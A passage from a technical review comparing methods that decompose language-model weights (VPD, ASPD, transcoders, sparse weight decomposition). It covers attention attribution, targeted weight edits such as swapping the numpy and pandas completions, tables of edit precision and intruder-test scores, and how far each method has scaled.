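They conclude that some facts originate as early as the first MLP. Alternatively, the edit may damage the model's recognition of the name, so that it fails to recall the sport along with other facts about Woods. Testing whether the model still recalls those other facts after the edit would help decide between these explanations.

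Vigouroux and Sharkey object more generally to decomposing a model using so few inputs. In the pentagon network, a decomposition trained only on input 2 has to reproduce the corresponding column of W, but the other columns of its components can take any values because the training data doesn't activate them. Ablating such a component can therefore have unpredictable effects on other inputs.

### Describing attention with features

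SAEs, like VPD, can split an attention score into pairs. If an SAE rebuilds x and y as sums of latents' directions, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents, plus terms for the SAE's biases and errors. With 32 latents active at each position, each score has 1,024 pairs. These pairs show what information makes a head attend to a token, which was missing from the graph of Claude answering a multiple-choice question. But an always-active behaviour, such as attending to the previous token, would probably appear mostly in the bias terms, which have no labels.

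Bushnaq and colleagues credit Kamath and colleagues with extending transcoder graphs to attention, but say that this approach did not divide attention into units that can span heads. In a post about their paper, Bushnaq and colleagues add that SAEs and transcoders have historically struggled with attention layers. Both criticisms come from a rival group. Like weight decomposition, the low-rank sparse replacement for attention has units that span heads. VPD's advantage is that researchers can remove its pairs from the model directly, because the pairs consist of the model's own weights.

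### Making every emoticon look surprised

If weight components are a model's real mechanisms, changing one should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their model end every emoticon with the letter "o", as in the surprised face ":o". They couldn't simply change what follows a colon, because colons have many other uses.

Six subcomponents in an MLP matrix of layer 2 were active specifically on the first characters of emoticons. The researchers chose one of them, uvᵀ, and replaced only the direction it writes:

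new W = W + (u′ − u)vᵀ

Here u′ is a vector that makes "o" more likely whenever the subcomponent is active. The longer u′ is, the more often the model predicts "o" and the larger the side effects.

The researchers compared this edit with low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which are small trained additions to a weight matrix. They trained the adapters to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while leaving other predictions unchanged. They then measured side effects on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on all text where the chosen subcomponent was unimportant. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on both measures. Those trained on only 10 examples had smaller side effects than the edit near emoticons, where they had been trained, but larger ones on text in general.

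Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They suggest that editing by hand could be useful when labelled examples are scarce. That advantage is reduced because finding the subcomponent had already required training VPD on billions of tokens. But the comparison also helped the adapters, whose training examples came from the places where VPD's subcomponent was important. The hand edit used the first technique they tried, and another layer lies between the edited matrix and the output, so a better choice of u′ might reduce the side effects.

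### Swapping two memorised completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey got cleaner results with a version of VPD that decomposes only the parts of a model used on chosen inputs. It trains on two streams of text, the chosen inputs and ordinary text. On the chosen inputs, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output even when an adversary ablates Δ, the part of each matrix that the subcomponents leave out. On ordinary text, Δ stays at full strength, and the importance loss discourages the subcomponents from being active unless they are needed.

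They applied this to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, using two Python prompts: "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". The decomposition found 248 subcomponents, some of them specific to one prompt. Ablating these erased the completions and barely changed predictions on other text, with a divergence below 0.01. When they trained on the two prompts alone, as in the GPT-2 study, ablating any of the subcomponents had heavy side effects.

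They also exchanged the directions that two subcomponents write. Ignoring a scaling factor, the change was

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ → u₂v₁ᵀ + u₁v₂ᵀ

After they made this swap in two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including in natural code. On most other tokens the divergence stayed below 0.1, even where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. This is a better test than the ablations because the subcomponents weren't trained to work after a swap. But they tried only these two pairs, did not compare the edits with fine-tuning, and concede that short memorised sequences are easy targets.

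Backup mechanisms could be a serious problem for anyone trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If two mechanisms do the same job, the importance loss favours listing only one, and deleting everything listed would leave the other in place. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model with a deliberate backup, and their decomposition missed many of the duplicated parts. They found no sign of this problem for numpy and pandas, but some preliminary evidence of it in a larger decomposition of how a model processes CSS, the language for styling web pages.

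A precise edit doesn't prove that a method has found the right units. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) split weight matrices into units that each read and write only a few entries. They used the direction one unit reads to make GPT-2 small favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". For a similar change in that preference, this edit affected seven unrelated prompts less than an adapter did, but an edit that used the prompt's own activation, without any decomposition, affected those prompts even less. The unit's edit was also weak. Even at the strongest setting shown, it multiplied the odds of "down" over "left" by only about 1.24.

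### Edits scored by features

Cao and colleagues compared edits more systematically, on the same three matrices they used for the intruder test. They trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output. For each target latent, they estimated which components affected it most and subtracted them from the real weights. They then measured the share of the total change in the SAE's latents that fell on the target, and divided it by the share for the same number of random components. A ratio of 1 means the chosen components did no better than random ones.

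| Method and number of target latents | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD, one | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder for a single matrix, one | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD, one | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ASPD, up to 50 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| Transcoder for a single matrix, up to 50 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| VPD, up to 50 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The ratios exaggerate ASPD's lead on Qwen. When an edit had one target, 5.3% of the total change fell on that target for ASPD, 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for VPD. ASPD and the transcoder were therefore about equally precise. ASPD's ratio is higher mainly because its random edits were less precise (about 0.8%, compared with 2% for the transcoder). VPD's edits were clearly less precise than ASPD's, but by a factor of about 2.7 rather than 7.

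The scoring may also favour activation-based methods. The targets are SAE latents, and ASPD and the transcoder learn their units with the same kind of sparsity rule as the SAE, at the same average sparsity. A weight component that performs one operation on many features, such as the rotation for the days of the week, would score badly even if it were a real mechanism. The SAE may also have latents for distinctions that later layers do not use, and VPD's training objective does not reward separating them. A fairer test would also score edits by how they change the model's predictions.

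### VPD in other researchers' hands

VPD also did badly on the intruder test, which doesn't depend on an SAE. Cao and colleagues repeated the test with the 0.1 threshold that had helped VPD on its developers' own model.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder for a single matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD, all scores above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
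| VPD, scores above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with a local objective, scores above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Random guessing scores 0.20. The threshold raises VPD's score to the transcoder's level on GPT-2 small but hardly raises it on the two larger models. Adding a local objective as well, which trains VPD to reproduce the matrix's output, raises the score well above guessing on both. Cao and colleagues conclude that neither version produces interpretable components on these models, but that is too strong for the version with the local objective.

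The long path of VPD's training signal, the proposed cause of its poor results, can't be the whole explanation. The GPT-2 matrix is in the first of 12 layers and the Gemma matrix is halfway through 26, so the signal crosses about the same number of layers in both, yet VPD scored 0.37 on one and 0.20 on the other. The matrices also do different jobs. The GPT-2 matrix feeds an MLP's neurons, the Gemma matrix takes input from them, and the Qwen matrix writes the output of attention. Because the experiment used only one matrix per model, it can't separate the effect of a model's size from that of the matrix's job.

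The people who trained the VPD baseline were also proposing a rival method, so poor tuning may have caused its failure. But Yan and colleagues also had trouble when they used VPD to replace one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. The model's predictions improved only after very long training, then levelled off before they were accurate enough for a fair comparison of circuits. Training VPD on the matrix's own output solved the problem. Yan and colleagues were also proposing their own method, and both groups decomposed single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 together. Still, both groups ran into trouble independently and got better results with a local objective, so a problem with VPD's training is more likely than a careless baseline.

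### How far each method has scaled

Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition in May 2026 as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". Apart from transcoders, the largest decompositions so far are small by that standard.

| Method | Every layer | One matrix, or the parts used on a few inputs |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, by its developers | 4-layer model with 67 million weights | 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings |
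| ASPD | GPT-2 small | Qwen-3-8B |
| Sparse weight decomposition | GPT-2 small | Qwen3.5-27B |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku (MLPs only) | |

Sparse weight decomposition, the method of Yan and colleagues, scales easily because it doesn't train a separate network. It approximates a matrix W as the product AB of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. On a single matrix in GPT-2 small, this decomposition needed a few thousand tokens of data to reach a low error, while transcoders and the local version of VPD needed about a million. Replacing all 48 of the model's attention and MLP matrices caused errors to build up, giving a loss of 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries lowered the loss to 3.44, about the same as that of a weight-sparse model trained from scratch on 140 times as much text.

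Yan and colleagues also needed far fewer nonzero weights to build circuits for four simple tasks. That measure favours their method, which limits nonzero weights by design. A dense rank-one piece of the GPT-2 matrix has 3,840 of them, however simple its function. The count also depends on the axes of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary. Rotating them and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged but give different sparse units. No gate switches these units off, so they don't meet VPD's standard of being unnecessary on most inputs. The researchers caution against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning.

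Decomposing only part of a model's behaviour is another way to save compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey extracted the subcomponents the four-layer model uses to process CSS, using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. They found 1,638, compared with 9,972 for the whole model. Running the model with only these subcomponents gave predictions fairly close to the original's on CSS and ruined them on every other language tested. Some subcomponents were surprisingly specific, such as one that was active on CSS indentation but not Python indentation.

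However, targeting changes the units the method finds. For the numpy and pandas prompts, the targeted method found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model, while the same prompts activate at least 1,708 in the full decomposition. Two subcomponents that are always active together on the chosen prompts can merge into one. The same happens in the identity layer, where targeting a single input gives one rank-one piece that copies only that input's direction, and targeting three inputs gives the whole rank-two matrix. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore advise researchers to choose target data that separates the mechanisms they care about, which requires some idea of what those mechanisms are.
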